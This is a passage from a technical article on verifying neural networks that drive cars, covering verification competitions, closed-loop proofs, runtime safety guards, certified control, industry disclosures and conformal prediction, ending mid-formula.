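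Verifiers are software too, so they can have bugs. A tool in the competition gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. One set of problems contains only false specifications with well-hidden counterexamples, so a tool that "proves" one almost certainly has a bug.

### Deciding what to prove

Even if a verifier were fast enough for the network in a real car, an engineer would still have to specify what it should prove.

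A small change to an image is easy to define mathematically. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original and x′ᵢ its brightness in the changed version, the set of inputs is every image with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, where ε is the largest change allowed. The traffic sign problems in VNN-COMP are of this kind, with three test images for each of three networks and five values of ε, or 45 problems in all. Solving all 45 would establish what the networks do only for slightly altered versions of at most nine photographs.

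A car's makers would like to prove that the network detects the pedestrian in every image that contains one. Nobody can formally specify that set of images, because nobody can define a human in terms of pixels. A formula that picked out exactly those images would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

A larger ε doesn't solve this. As Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set large enough to include the night-time version of a daytime image also includes images that no camera could produce. The network may well fail on some of those, and a verifier can't distinguish such failures from ones that matter.

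The aircraft network in the table doesn't have this problem. Its five inputs describe the aircraft's state, so engineers could write ten specifications using quantities with a clear meaning. Checking them originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Tools in the competition now have just under two minutes for each.

Some researchers try to give images a similar description. The image generator in the table takes a distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the original distance over a small range of the five inputs. Using the generator replaces "every image of a vehicle 20 m away" with "every image that this generator can produce for 20 m", which a computer can handle. But someone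 still has to show that the generator's images cover what a real camera will record, and the evidence for that can only be statistical.

### From one output to a whole drive

A proof about a network's individual outputs doesn't show that a car is safe, because each action the car takes changes the network's next input. VNN-COMP's specifications are open-loop, meaning that they cover only individual outputs. Sasaki (2026) describes a sister competition on closed-loop behaviour, in which the network controls a moving system.

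*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how to prove that a car stays safe indefinitely by reasoning about one decision at a time. The paper first uses a toy example in which a car must keep its position p above zero. A network chooses the car's velocity v, which the car keeps for at most T seconds. The car is safe until the next decision if p + Tv > 0. If the network's choice satisfies this condition for every p above zero, the car will still be above zero at the next decision, so the same argument applies to every later decision.

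The main model used by Prebet and colleagues has a self-driving car and another car on a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate and brake freely within fixed limits. The self-driving car makes a decision at least every T seconds, and its brakes always deliver at least a minimum force. When the self-driving car is behind, it must still be able to stop in time if the other car brakes as hard as it can, a condition much like the one in RSS. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, they proved that a car whose every decision meets this condition will never hit the one in front. The proof leaves the limits and reaction time as symbols, so it covers any values that fit the assumptions.

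They then checked whether two trained networks meet the condition in every state from which a crash is avoidable. The networks received positions and speeds as numbers rather than camera images, and chose between braking, accelerating and doing neither. Both networks failed the check. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions where the first network made unsafe decisions. Simulations that started from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, and braking could have prevented all of them. When the front car braked hard, there were 3,593 crashes.

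Prebet and colleagues blame the training simulator, in which front cars seldom braked hard and the network's own car always had full braking power. For the second network, they made emergency braking common in training. They also cut its size to two layers of 16 neurons, because the computation needed to find all the unsafe regions grows exponentially with size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives behind a hard-braking car, which on its own would put the crash rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Both results can be true because the 0.3% bound applies only to starting positions like those in the 1,000 drives, while the verifier covers all starting positions.

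Prebet and colleagues proved that a driving condition is safe and that two networks violate it. The condition is still useful as the basis of a runtime guard. In a test where the front car braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives without a guard and in none with one.

Prebet and colleagues also found mismatches between the simulator and the written description of the problem. In the simulator's original setting, the "brake" command lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by lowering the target to 15 m/s and speeding up. In the tests of the second network, 221 simulated crashes happened even though the car braked fully from a state that was safe according to the proof. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated motion in time steps that were too long, and they disappeared with shorter steps. The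 researchers mostly treat the proof's model as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they admit that in general the simulator can be right and the model wrong.

### When the input is a camera image

Prebet and colleagues' networks were given the exact positions of both cars. A car that uses a camera to stay in its lane has only a network's estimate of its position. Sayan Mitra's group uses a perception contract, as in the braking example, to prove that the car stays in its lane as long as the network's error is within a limit.

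A simplified version shows how such a proof goes. Suppose a car has 60 cm of room on either side, and at each step it corrects half of the offset from the lane's centre that the network reports. If the true offset is y and the network's error is e, the next offset is

y − ½(y + e) = ½y − ½e

If the error is never more than 40 cm, a car up to 60 cm from the centre will be at most 30 + 20 = 50 cm away after the next step, so it never leaves the lane. With errors of up to 80 cm, the same calculation gives 70 cm, and the proof fails.

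A realistic model must also include the car's heading, speed and steering, but the argument has the same form. It is a proof about a model of the car in which any error up to the limit can occur. The proof does not depend on the size of the network, but the evidence that the network's error stays within the limit is again only statistical.

Ghalan and colleagues calculate bounds on the network itself. They trained four small networks to steer from camera images in the simulator CARLA, two for a highway and two for a city road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only in clear weather and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs and control only the steering. The car travels at a constant 20 mph (about 9 m/s).

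To specify fog, Ghalan and colleagues recorded two images from the same position on the road, one clear and one foggy, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The number s sets the amount of fog in the image, from none at s = 0 to full fog at s = 1. Only s varies, so the verifier has to handle one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. Night and low sun are modelled the same way. CROWN then calculates how far each disturbance could move the steering away from the network's own output on the clear image, for every value of s and at positions all along the road.

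The next step is to set a limit on steering error. If a car with wheelbase L drives at speed v with a small constant steering error δ, it moves sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L) in T seconds. The car in the study has 67 cm of room on either side and a wheelbase of about 3 m. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84° uses up all the room. A network is certified if its error, averaged over the whole route, stays below this limit even when s takes its worst value at every position.

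The certificates partly match what happened when the networks drove. Excluding clear weather, where there is nothing to compare, the certificates match all six highway results. Networks with a certificate stayed in their lane, and those without one left it. However, Ghalan and colleagues chose T by looking at when cars left the lane on that same highway. They kept T unchanged for the city road, which makes it a better test, and there the certificates match four of six results. In the other two, fog and night for the network trained in all four conditions, the car stayed in its lane but the network didn't get a certificate. Ghalan and colleagues found that the network's average error could exceed the limit, but only if the strength of the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next in the worst possible way.

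On the city road, the network trained only in clear weather left its lane in full-strength fog and in full-strength low sun. At full strength, its calculated steering error was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun, so a check at that strength alone would have passed it. The error was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 101% of the limit in fog (s = 0.41) and 187% in low sun (s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. That doesn't explain the failures they observed, which occurred at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. They plan to test the intermediate strengths in later work.

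The certificate also allows serious errors, because it averages the error over the whole route. The city route has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds apart. An error ten times the limit at six positions in a row would last nearly ten seconds and surely take the car out of its lane, but the average would be only 45% of the limit if there were no error elsewhere. Ghalan and colleagues tried using the error at the worst position instead, and found that this rejected networks that drive well.

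Because the average is a sum, the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. With ten strengths at each of the 133 positions, 1,330 runs of the network would find it. The paper makes the task sound harder than it is by stressing that driving through them would take 10¹³³ combinations, whereas the calculation takes minutes. Unlike the 1,330 runs, the calculation also covers all the strengths in between.

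Ghalan and colleagues proved a limit on the network's average steering error for blended images at fixed positions. The conclusion that this limit keeps the car in its lane depends on a simplified model of steering and a value of T fitted to earlier drives. It also matters whether a half-and-half blend affects the network as half-strength fog would. The team rejected a standard formula for fog because its images looked right but changed the steering far more than CARLA's own fog did, and the same could be true of the blends.

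This is close to the limit of what researchers have published for networks that drive from camera images. An August 2026 survey by Guan and colleagues found that most public papers on end-to-end driving report measured safety improvements, not formal guarantees. The improvements come from changes such as adding separate emergency braking or penalising collisions during training, and the evidence is mostly benchmark scores. The survey leaves out commercial systems whose makers publish too little to compare, so a company could have stronger proofs that it hasn't released.

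## Can a checked guard make an unverified driver safe?

In a test by Prebet and colleagues, a runtime guard prevented every crash, although the network it checked had not improved. If a guard keeps the car safe whatever the planner proposes, engineers can leave the planner unverified.

Proofs take a lot of work, so the size of the guard matters. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its verification took about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A guard can be much smaller than seL4.

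### Switching to a fallback controller

One kind of guard keeps a second, simpler controller in reserve. Jackson and colleagues describe a general version called Simplex. Its designers first define which states are safe. They then define a smaller "recovery region" of states from which the fallback controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller drives inside that region, and the fallback takes over at the edge. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747.

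Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which takes 40 m to stop it from 20 m/s. The guard has to take over slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 s and the planner might accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the car could be 2 m closer by the next check and travelling at 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.8 m to stop. The guard must switch to braking when the obstacle is 42.8 m away. That distance is enough for any planner that stays within the acceleration limit, including one designed to cause a crash.

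NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* applies the same idea to a car between two obstacles on a line. Whenever the stretch of road it needs to stop is about to touch an obstacle, the car slows down at least as fast as a fixed schedule requires, so it never hits either one.

The drawback is that the car can brake hard and suddenly at the edge of the region, because the planner has full control up to that point and none beyond it.

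### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the planner gradually. It is a number h, calculated from the state of the car, that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require every command to satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop a car from ever getting closer to anything. The newer condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

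The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant. Then h is at least h(0)·e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 20 m is at least 7.4 m after one second and 2.7 m after two.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let d be the distance, v the speed, u the acceleration (negative for braking) and b the braking the car can always achieve. The natural margin is the distance that would be left over if the car braked now:

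h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the limits on acceleration are:

| Distance | Margin h | Limit if γ = 0.5 | Limit if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | +5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
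| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The guard then picks the allowed command closest to the planner's. With γ = 1 and the obstacle 50 m away, it would replace a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², but pass a proposal to brake at 3 m/s². A smaller γ makes the guard intervene earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar adjustable setting for industrial systems. It also presents a faster learned approximation, but the guarantee covers only the exact version.

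When there are several commands, finding the closest allowed combination is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues tried this in simulation on adaptive cruise control, where the driver may choose a higher speed than that of the car ahead. They made the safe distance a hard constraint and the chosen speed a soft one, so the car drops below the chosen speed when the two conflict.

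If h were the distance d, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain u. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so at that instant no command could affect whether the condition holds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such guards, suggests higher-order barrier functions for cases like this. Here the v²/(2b) term solves the problem, because its rate of change contains u.

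There may also be no allowed command. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the guard still requires braking of at least 5 m/s² at 40 m. For systems with simple linear dynamics, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that an engineer can run beforehand to find where an allowed command always exists within the limits of the brakes or motors.

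### Traffic rules on the final command

City driving involves more than stopping distances. In August 2026 a team from Colombia and Saudi Arabia tested a guard with five traffic rules on TransFuser v6 (TFv6), an end-to-end model that drives using cameras, lidar and radar. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, left the model as it was and changed only the commands it sent to the car. Their rules are:

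- brake for solid objects on the planned path, at a distance based on RSS;
- keep to the urban speed limit;
- stop at red lights;
- give way to pedestrians who are in the car's path or about to enter it;
- steer less sharply at higher speeds, so that the tyres keep their grip.

The first four rules limit a single number that runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the last limits steering. As with a barrier function, the guard picks the closest command that all the rules allow.

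The main test was Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 short routes with rare hazards in the CARLA simulator. The routes come in pairs that share the same road and hazard. One route in each pair has objects and layouts like those in training, and the other has unfamiliar ones. The team drove each route three times. They also ran Bench2Drive, whose scenarios TFv6 already handles well.

| Result | TFv6 alone | With guard |
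|---|---|---|
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success, Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a collision with the surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Unfamiliar routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes where the car was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

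TFv6 did better with the guard on unfamiliar routes, but the guard may not account for all of the improvement. The Fail2Drive figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, while the team ran the guarded version itself, so differences in setup could have contributed. Vehicle collisions occurred in about 14 of 300 runs without the guard and about 10 of 300 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

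In Bench2Drive's familiar scenes, adding the guard raised failures from 1.0% of routes to 5.2%. This suggests that the guard sometimes intervenes when the model is right, although Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write that it stays inactive then. They say the harm is mostly delay, since the guard can only slow the car, and argue that benchmarks shouldn't treat a cautious stop like a crash.

The guard's corrections are described as "safe by construction", but without a proof that a guarded car will stop in time. The red-light rule compares the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop at the line. At exactly that speed, the rule forbids throttle but doesn't require braking, whereas a barrier function built on the same formula would require the full braking that the formula assumes. The rule adds braking only above that speed, so the formula's safety margins have to make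 up for the late start. The rule is also weaker when the network is less confident that the light is red.

In one of the remaining failures, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard had no acceptable command to choose, so it stopped the car, which then ran out of time. The guard cannot find a path that the planner did not propose.

Other safety layers can adjust the path. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) generates small variations on a model's planned path and chooses the one with the best safety score. It also penalises unsafe paths in training. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the number of scenes in which the plan hit something, left the road or went the wrong way fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. The improvement is large, but without a proof there is no guaranteed limit on how often the remaining failures would happen on real roads.

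### Certified control

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard gets its list of objects and its map from TFv6, the model it is meant to check. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of problem is very hard to avoid in a car. They want a guard to be verifiable, tolerant (it steps in only when the proposed action is dangerous) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions), but argue that a conventional guard is unlikely to be all three.

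A guard can easily be sensitive if it never lets the car move, or tolerant if it never steps in, but to be both it has to distinguish real dangers from false alarms. That takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. A simple fallback controller helps a great deal in an aircraft, where the controller is the hard part, but it helps less in a car, where perception is harder than control.

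Suppose a simple guard brakes when at least 10% of lidar points come from something close. It can miss a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10% of the points. If engineers lower the threshold enough to catch the motorcycle, the guard may brake for snowflakes on an empty road. Filtering out snowflakes would help, but engineers would then have to verify the filter too. Jackson and colleagues judge existing systems by the same criteria. Automatic emergency braking may act too late, so it isn't sensitive enough. A guard based on RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is too complex to verify.

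Their solution, certified control, makes the main system supply evidence for each action in a "certificate", which the guard only has to check. To continue straight ahead, the main system filters out the lidar points caused by snow and submits the rest. Each point shows that nothing blocked the straight line between the sensor and the place that reflected the pulse. The lidar unit signs its data cryptographically, so the main system can leave points out but cannot invent them.

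The guard checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Anything wider and taller than the largest permitted gap would have blocked some of those points. If the main system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's points, it leaves a gap that is too large, and the guard rejects the certificate.

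Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale race car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The guard accepted certificates when the road ahead was clear apart from the confetti, and rejected them when the main system had wrongly filtered out the cables. They also proved by hand that the guard's code does what it should, and used a solver to check, for up to 100 points, that the three conditions rule out a large enough obstacle.

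The guard is 32 lines long, while the code that produces the certificate is 2,162. This comparison favors the guard, since 2,064 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 produce the certificate itself. But the difference would be far greater in a real car, where the main system would include large neural networks.

The certificate's guarantee is fairly narrow. It can miss a tall, thin pole, and it doesn't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. It shows that the lane is clear now but doesn't cover a car about to cross it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules from RSS for that case. They also designed certificates for lane markings in camera images, but hadn't verified the code that checks them. The proposal also assumes that the main system can justify its actions with evidence, which they doubt an end-to-end network can do.

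### What Waymo and NVIDIA have disclosed

In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls the validation layer that checks its cars' planned paths both "AI-based" and "a hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, a fixed rule forbids the car to cross on red but a neural network decides whether the light is red. The rule would then be only as reliable as the network.

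Waymo doesn't explain which parts of the layer are learned. It calls the layer independent, but a December 2025 Waymo post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the main model's outputs, so the layer may partly depend on the model it checks. Neither post includes a specification, a proof or a failure rate for the layer. The layer may work very well, but outsiders can't tell from what Waymo has published.

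NVIDIA has a different arrangement, which Matt Cragun, who manages its self-driving products, described at an industry summit in September 2026. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese account of the event, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one. The reasoning stack runs Alpamayo, NVIDIA's AI driving model.

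Much depends on how the arbitration layer chooses between Alpamayo's path and the classical stack's, and the account of Cragun's talk doesn't give the criteria. If the layer took the classical path whenever the two differed, the car would drive no better than the classical stack. If it can select Alpamayo's path instead, someone has to show that it does so only when that path is safe.

NVIDIA calls its classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified". SelfDrivingCars360's *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*, which reprints NVIDIA's text, says the operating system underneath complies with the strictest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems. NVIDIA describes the safety functions that run on top only as rule-based and "designed to behave within defined bounds". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* adds that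 TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified NVIDIA's development processes. This is useful evidence that the software was carefully built and handles faults predictably, but it doesn't prove that the perception is right or that the arbitration layer picks a safe path.

### Is a provable guard too strict?

David Manheim's LessWrong post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, suggests enclosing an unsafe AI driver in simple, provably safe code. One commenter doubted that this could work, arguing that either the code would restrict the car too much for it to drive well, or nobody could prove that the actions it allowed were safe.

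Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of his proposal, but thought it solvable. In his view, a guard that enforces RSS mostly has to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check. Lane changes add a simple distance formula, and right-of-way rules are simple too, "if the car correctly detects that the situation is one where they apply". The hardest RSS rule, about avoiding crashes that would be somebody else's fault, isn't needed to guarantee that the car won't be to blame.

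For following another car, Manheim is right, since a car can drive perfectly well with the two-second gap in the earlier RSS example.

The objection is much stronger in a city, where a guard has to account for whether a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will step out. Sensor readings can't establish what she will do next. If the guard is designed to allow for her stepping out, the car has to crawl past everyone on the pavement. The alternative is to rely on a prediction that she won't, but then the proof depends on that prediction. Tom Dietterich raised this in the same discussion, pointing out that cars also have to predict toddlers, deer and people on new kinds of vehicle. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' results also fit the objection, because their guard made the car slower and still had no proof.

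RSS avoids the dilemma by excluding behaviour it counts as unreasonable, but its proof is then only about blame, and the commenter asked about safety. Certified control is a better solution where it applies, because a sensor can directly show that a stretch of road is empty.

### Perception errors and unsafe stops

A conventional guard inherits any error in the perception it relies on. If the distance reading used by the barrier function above is always 5 m too high, an obstacle 40 m away appears to be 45 m away. With γ = 1, the guard then lets the planner brake as gently as 3.75 m/s² when the car needs 5 m/s². The car could hit the obstacle at up to about 7 m/s (25 km/h) without breaking the guard's rule. If perception misses the obstacle entirely, the guard sets no limit.

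A perception contract would let the guard allow for an error of known size. Dietterich thinks the problem of measuring a network's uncertainty is solved for familiar conditions but not for unfamiliar objects. Manheim agreed that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general.

A second source of perception helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the planner and the guard each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same object only once in a million. If the guard uses the planner's list of objects, it misses the same one in 1,000 that the planner does. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues got some of this benefit from radar, which detects solid objects without having to classify them. In one test, TFv6 mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, but the radar rule stopped the car.

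False alarms also matter because braking can be dangerous. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and a guard in the front car brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 5 m/s. Under RSS the driver behind is to blame for following too closely, but the guard's mistake triggered the crash. Certified control can also cause a needless stop when a bug prevents the main system from producing a good certificate for a safe action. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a problem when the intervention is risky.

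Driver-assistance systems have an easier fallback than driverless cars, which have to get themselves somewhere safe. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a guard for openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. None of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and doing nothing "is always a safe option", because the driver is supposed to be watching the road and can take over.

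Under many specifications, a stationary car counts as safe. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a rule that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. A car stopped on a railway crossing satisfies that rule. An engineer could add a rule about where the car may stop, but the guard would then have to determine where the crossing is and whether the car can clear it, which again depends on the map and on perception.

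## Can a guarantee be made about probabilities instead?

The proofs about braking and lane-keeping assume that a network's error stays within some limit, and nobody can prove that it always will. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a weaker but provable guarantee. It uses past errors to choose a limit that the next error will stay within with at least a chosen probability. The method doesn't depend on the network's internal workings, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size.

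### From past errors to a circle

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the method. Engineers keep some "calibration" data out of the network's training. They give each calibration case a score, which is high when the network was badly wrong, and use a value near the top of the sorted scores as the limit. For a new case, they keep every answer whose score would be within the limit. This set of answers contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the engineers chose.

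Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineers know how far off 99 past predictions were, and they choose α = 0.1. With n past errors, the limit is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 m, the engineers draw a circle of radius 1.2 m around each new prediction.

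This can be proved by ranking the new error together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The pedestrian is inside the circle whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Using the 89th smallest error would give only 89%.

This argument doesn't require the network to be accurate. If its predictions were random, the errors and the circle would be large, but the circle would still contain the pedestrian 90% of the time.

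### What the 90% refers to

The 90% guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each individual pedestrian. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, and their example can be adapted to a street. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are adults who walk steadily and 10% are children who run. Circles that contain every adult and miss every child would still satisfy the theorem.

A guarantee for each individual case would be much better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that no useful method can provide one without further assumptions, because its intervals would have infinite expected length. Engineers can instead calibrate adults and children separately, which gives a 90% guarantee for each group. This requires enough past errors for each group, and the car must correctly identify which group a pedestrian belongs to. If the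 network mistakes a child for an adult, the car uses the circle calibrated for adults.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, but engineers have only one. With 99 past errors, the true coverage (the share of future cases inside the circle) could easily be 85% or 94%. With 1,000, Angelopoulos and Bates put it between 88% and 92% in most cases. Long, Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 calibration samples from recorded traffic, each with 1,000 vehicle paths, in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55.4% of the samples gave 90% or more. Increasing the circle's average radius from 24.0 to 26.2 m raised that share to 99.7%.

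If a busy street has 20 pedestrians, each with a 90% circle, and the misses are unrelated, the chance that all 20 circles are right is only 12%. Engineers can fix this by scoring each past scene by its largest error, which leads to bigger circles that are all right at once 90% of the time. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for a robot, covering a fixed list of objects and moments. The guarantee doesn't cover the time between those moments, or show that the robot has a feasible way to respond.

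### How small can α be?

A car that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and at α = 0.1 about 3,600 of them would be misses. Most would do no harm, because the pedestrian would be far from the car's path. A developer would still want a far smaller α.

With 99 past errors, the smallest usable α is 0.01, and the radius is then the largest error in the sample. For any smaller α, the radius would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the circle has to be infinitely large. In general, the smallest usable α with n past errors is 1/(n + 1).

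An α of one in a hundred million, or about one miss in 2,800 hours at ten predictions a second, would therefore take 99,999,999 calibration cases. The radius would be the largest error among them, so one mislabelled pedestrian could make it too large to be useful. The same limit applies to whole drives. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses α = (k + 1)/(N + 1) for k failures in N test runs, so 999 runs without a failure support a failure rate of 0.1% and no lower. Estimates of crash rates from miles driven are limited in much the same way.

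Recordings of real driving also rarely contain many safety violations. For this reason, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which calibrates predictions of whether a system will stay safe, uses a racing-car game and other simple systems instead of Waymo's public recordings.

### Certifying the path instead of the pedestrian

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate the car's clearance, or how close it will come to other road users, which a circle around a pedestrian doesn't directly show. Their planner generates 15 four-second candidate paths and picks one. The score is how much the clearance forecast at planning time exceeds the chosen path's clearance from the recorded traffic. They score only the chosen path, which matters because a planner that picks the best-looking of 15 paths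 will tend to pick one whose clearance it has overestimated.

The experiment used 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. For a target of 90%, the correction was 1.43 m, so a path forecast to stay 2 m clear of everything gets a certified clearance of 0.57 m. The certified figure held in 93.3% of the test drives. But only 68.7% of the paths had a certified clearance of zero or more. Raising the target to 95% increased the correction to 3.66 m and reduced that share to 40.7%.

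A more pessimistic forecast helped a lot. When Chang and Ahmed averaged the worst 10% of simulated futures instead of relying on a single one, the correction for the 90% target shrank to 0.03 m, because the forecast already included most of the caution. Coverage was 96.7%, and 87.3% of paths passed.

The theorem limits how often a path both passes and turns out to be too close. If the limit is 10% and 68.7% of paths pass, up to 14.6% of the passing paths could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. In the test, the figure was far lower, at one drive in 150. The recorded traffic couldn't react to the planner's chosen path, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving.

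### When the future stops resembling the past

The proof's claim that the new error is "equally likely to have any rank" depends on an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of cases Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution, so swapping past and future cases would not change any probability. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement.

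Driving data often don't meet this condition. Errors a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 99 errors from one pedestrian give little more information than one. Chang and Ahmed avoid this by counting each drive as one case. Conditions can also differ from those in the data, since a new city may have different crossings and people walk differently on ice. If engineers calibrate on a cautious car and then use the circles to let it pass closer to people, those people will be reacting to a less cautious car than the one in the data. A software update can have the same effect.

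Long and colleagues measured what two such changes do. They took 49,787 recorded paths from nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, and predicted that each vehicle would keep its speed and heading for six seconds. Calibrating on Boston and testing on Singapore made almost no difference, since the 90th-percentile error was 23.9 m in one and 23.7 m in the other. Calibrating on vehicles going straight and testing on vehicles that turned made a big one:

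| Calibration | Tested on | Average radius | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | All vehicles | 24.0 m | 90.1% |
| Straight driving | Turning | 20.3 m | 66.9% |
| Straight driving, allowing errors to shift by 8 m | Turning | 31.1 m | 91.8% |
| Straight driving, allowing a 5 m shift plus 5% of cases with any error | Turning | 36.7 m | 96.9% |

These circles are far too big to use for driving. One with a radius of 24 m is wider than most motorways. They are this big largely because the prediction method is so crude. A trained network should predict much more accurately, but it could lose coverage in the same way.

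The Singapore result isn't very reassuring either. Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately as a check, and the correction based on a single forecast was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. They warn against ranking the cities, because they had only 50 calibration drives per city and a few large errors account for the Singapore figure. Still, using the Pittsburgh correction in Singapore would have left very little margin. Whether a move breaks the guarantee depends on whether it changes the errors, which is hard to know in advance.

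### What versions for shifting data buy, and what they cost

If engineers know exactly how the mix of cases has changed, for example that children are now twice as common but move as they did before, they can give more weight to past errors on cases with children. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) lists this reweighting among several extensions of the method. Reweighting doesn't help if children behave differently than before.

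The methods behind the last two rows of the table allow for a wider range of changes, up to a limit the engineer must supply. Long and colleagues had the turning data and could check that their limits were large enough. A company about to enter a new city can't make that check, and Long and colleagues name estimating the limit from data as an open problem.

Online methods need no such limit. Gibbs and Candès introduced one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that adjusts the radius q after every prediction:

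q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

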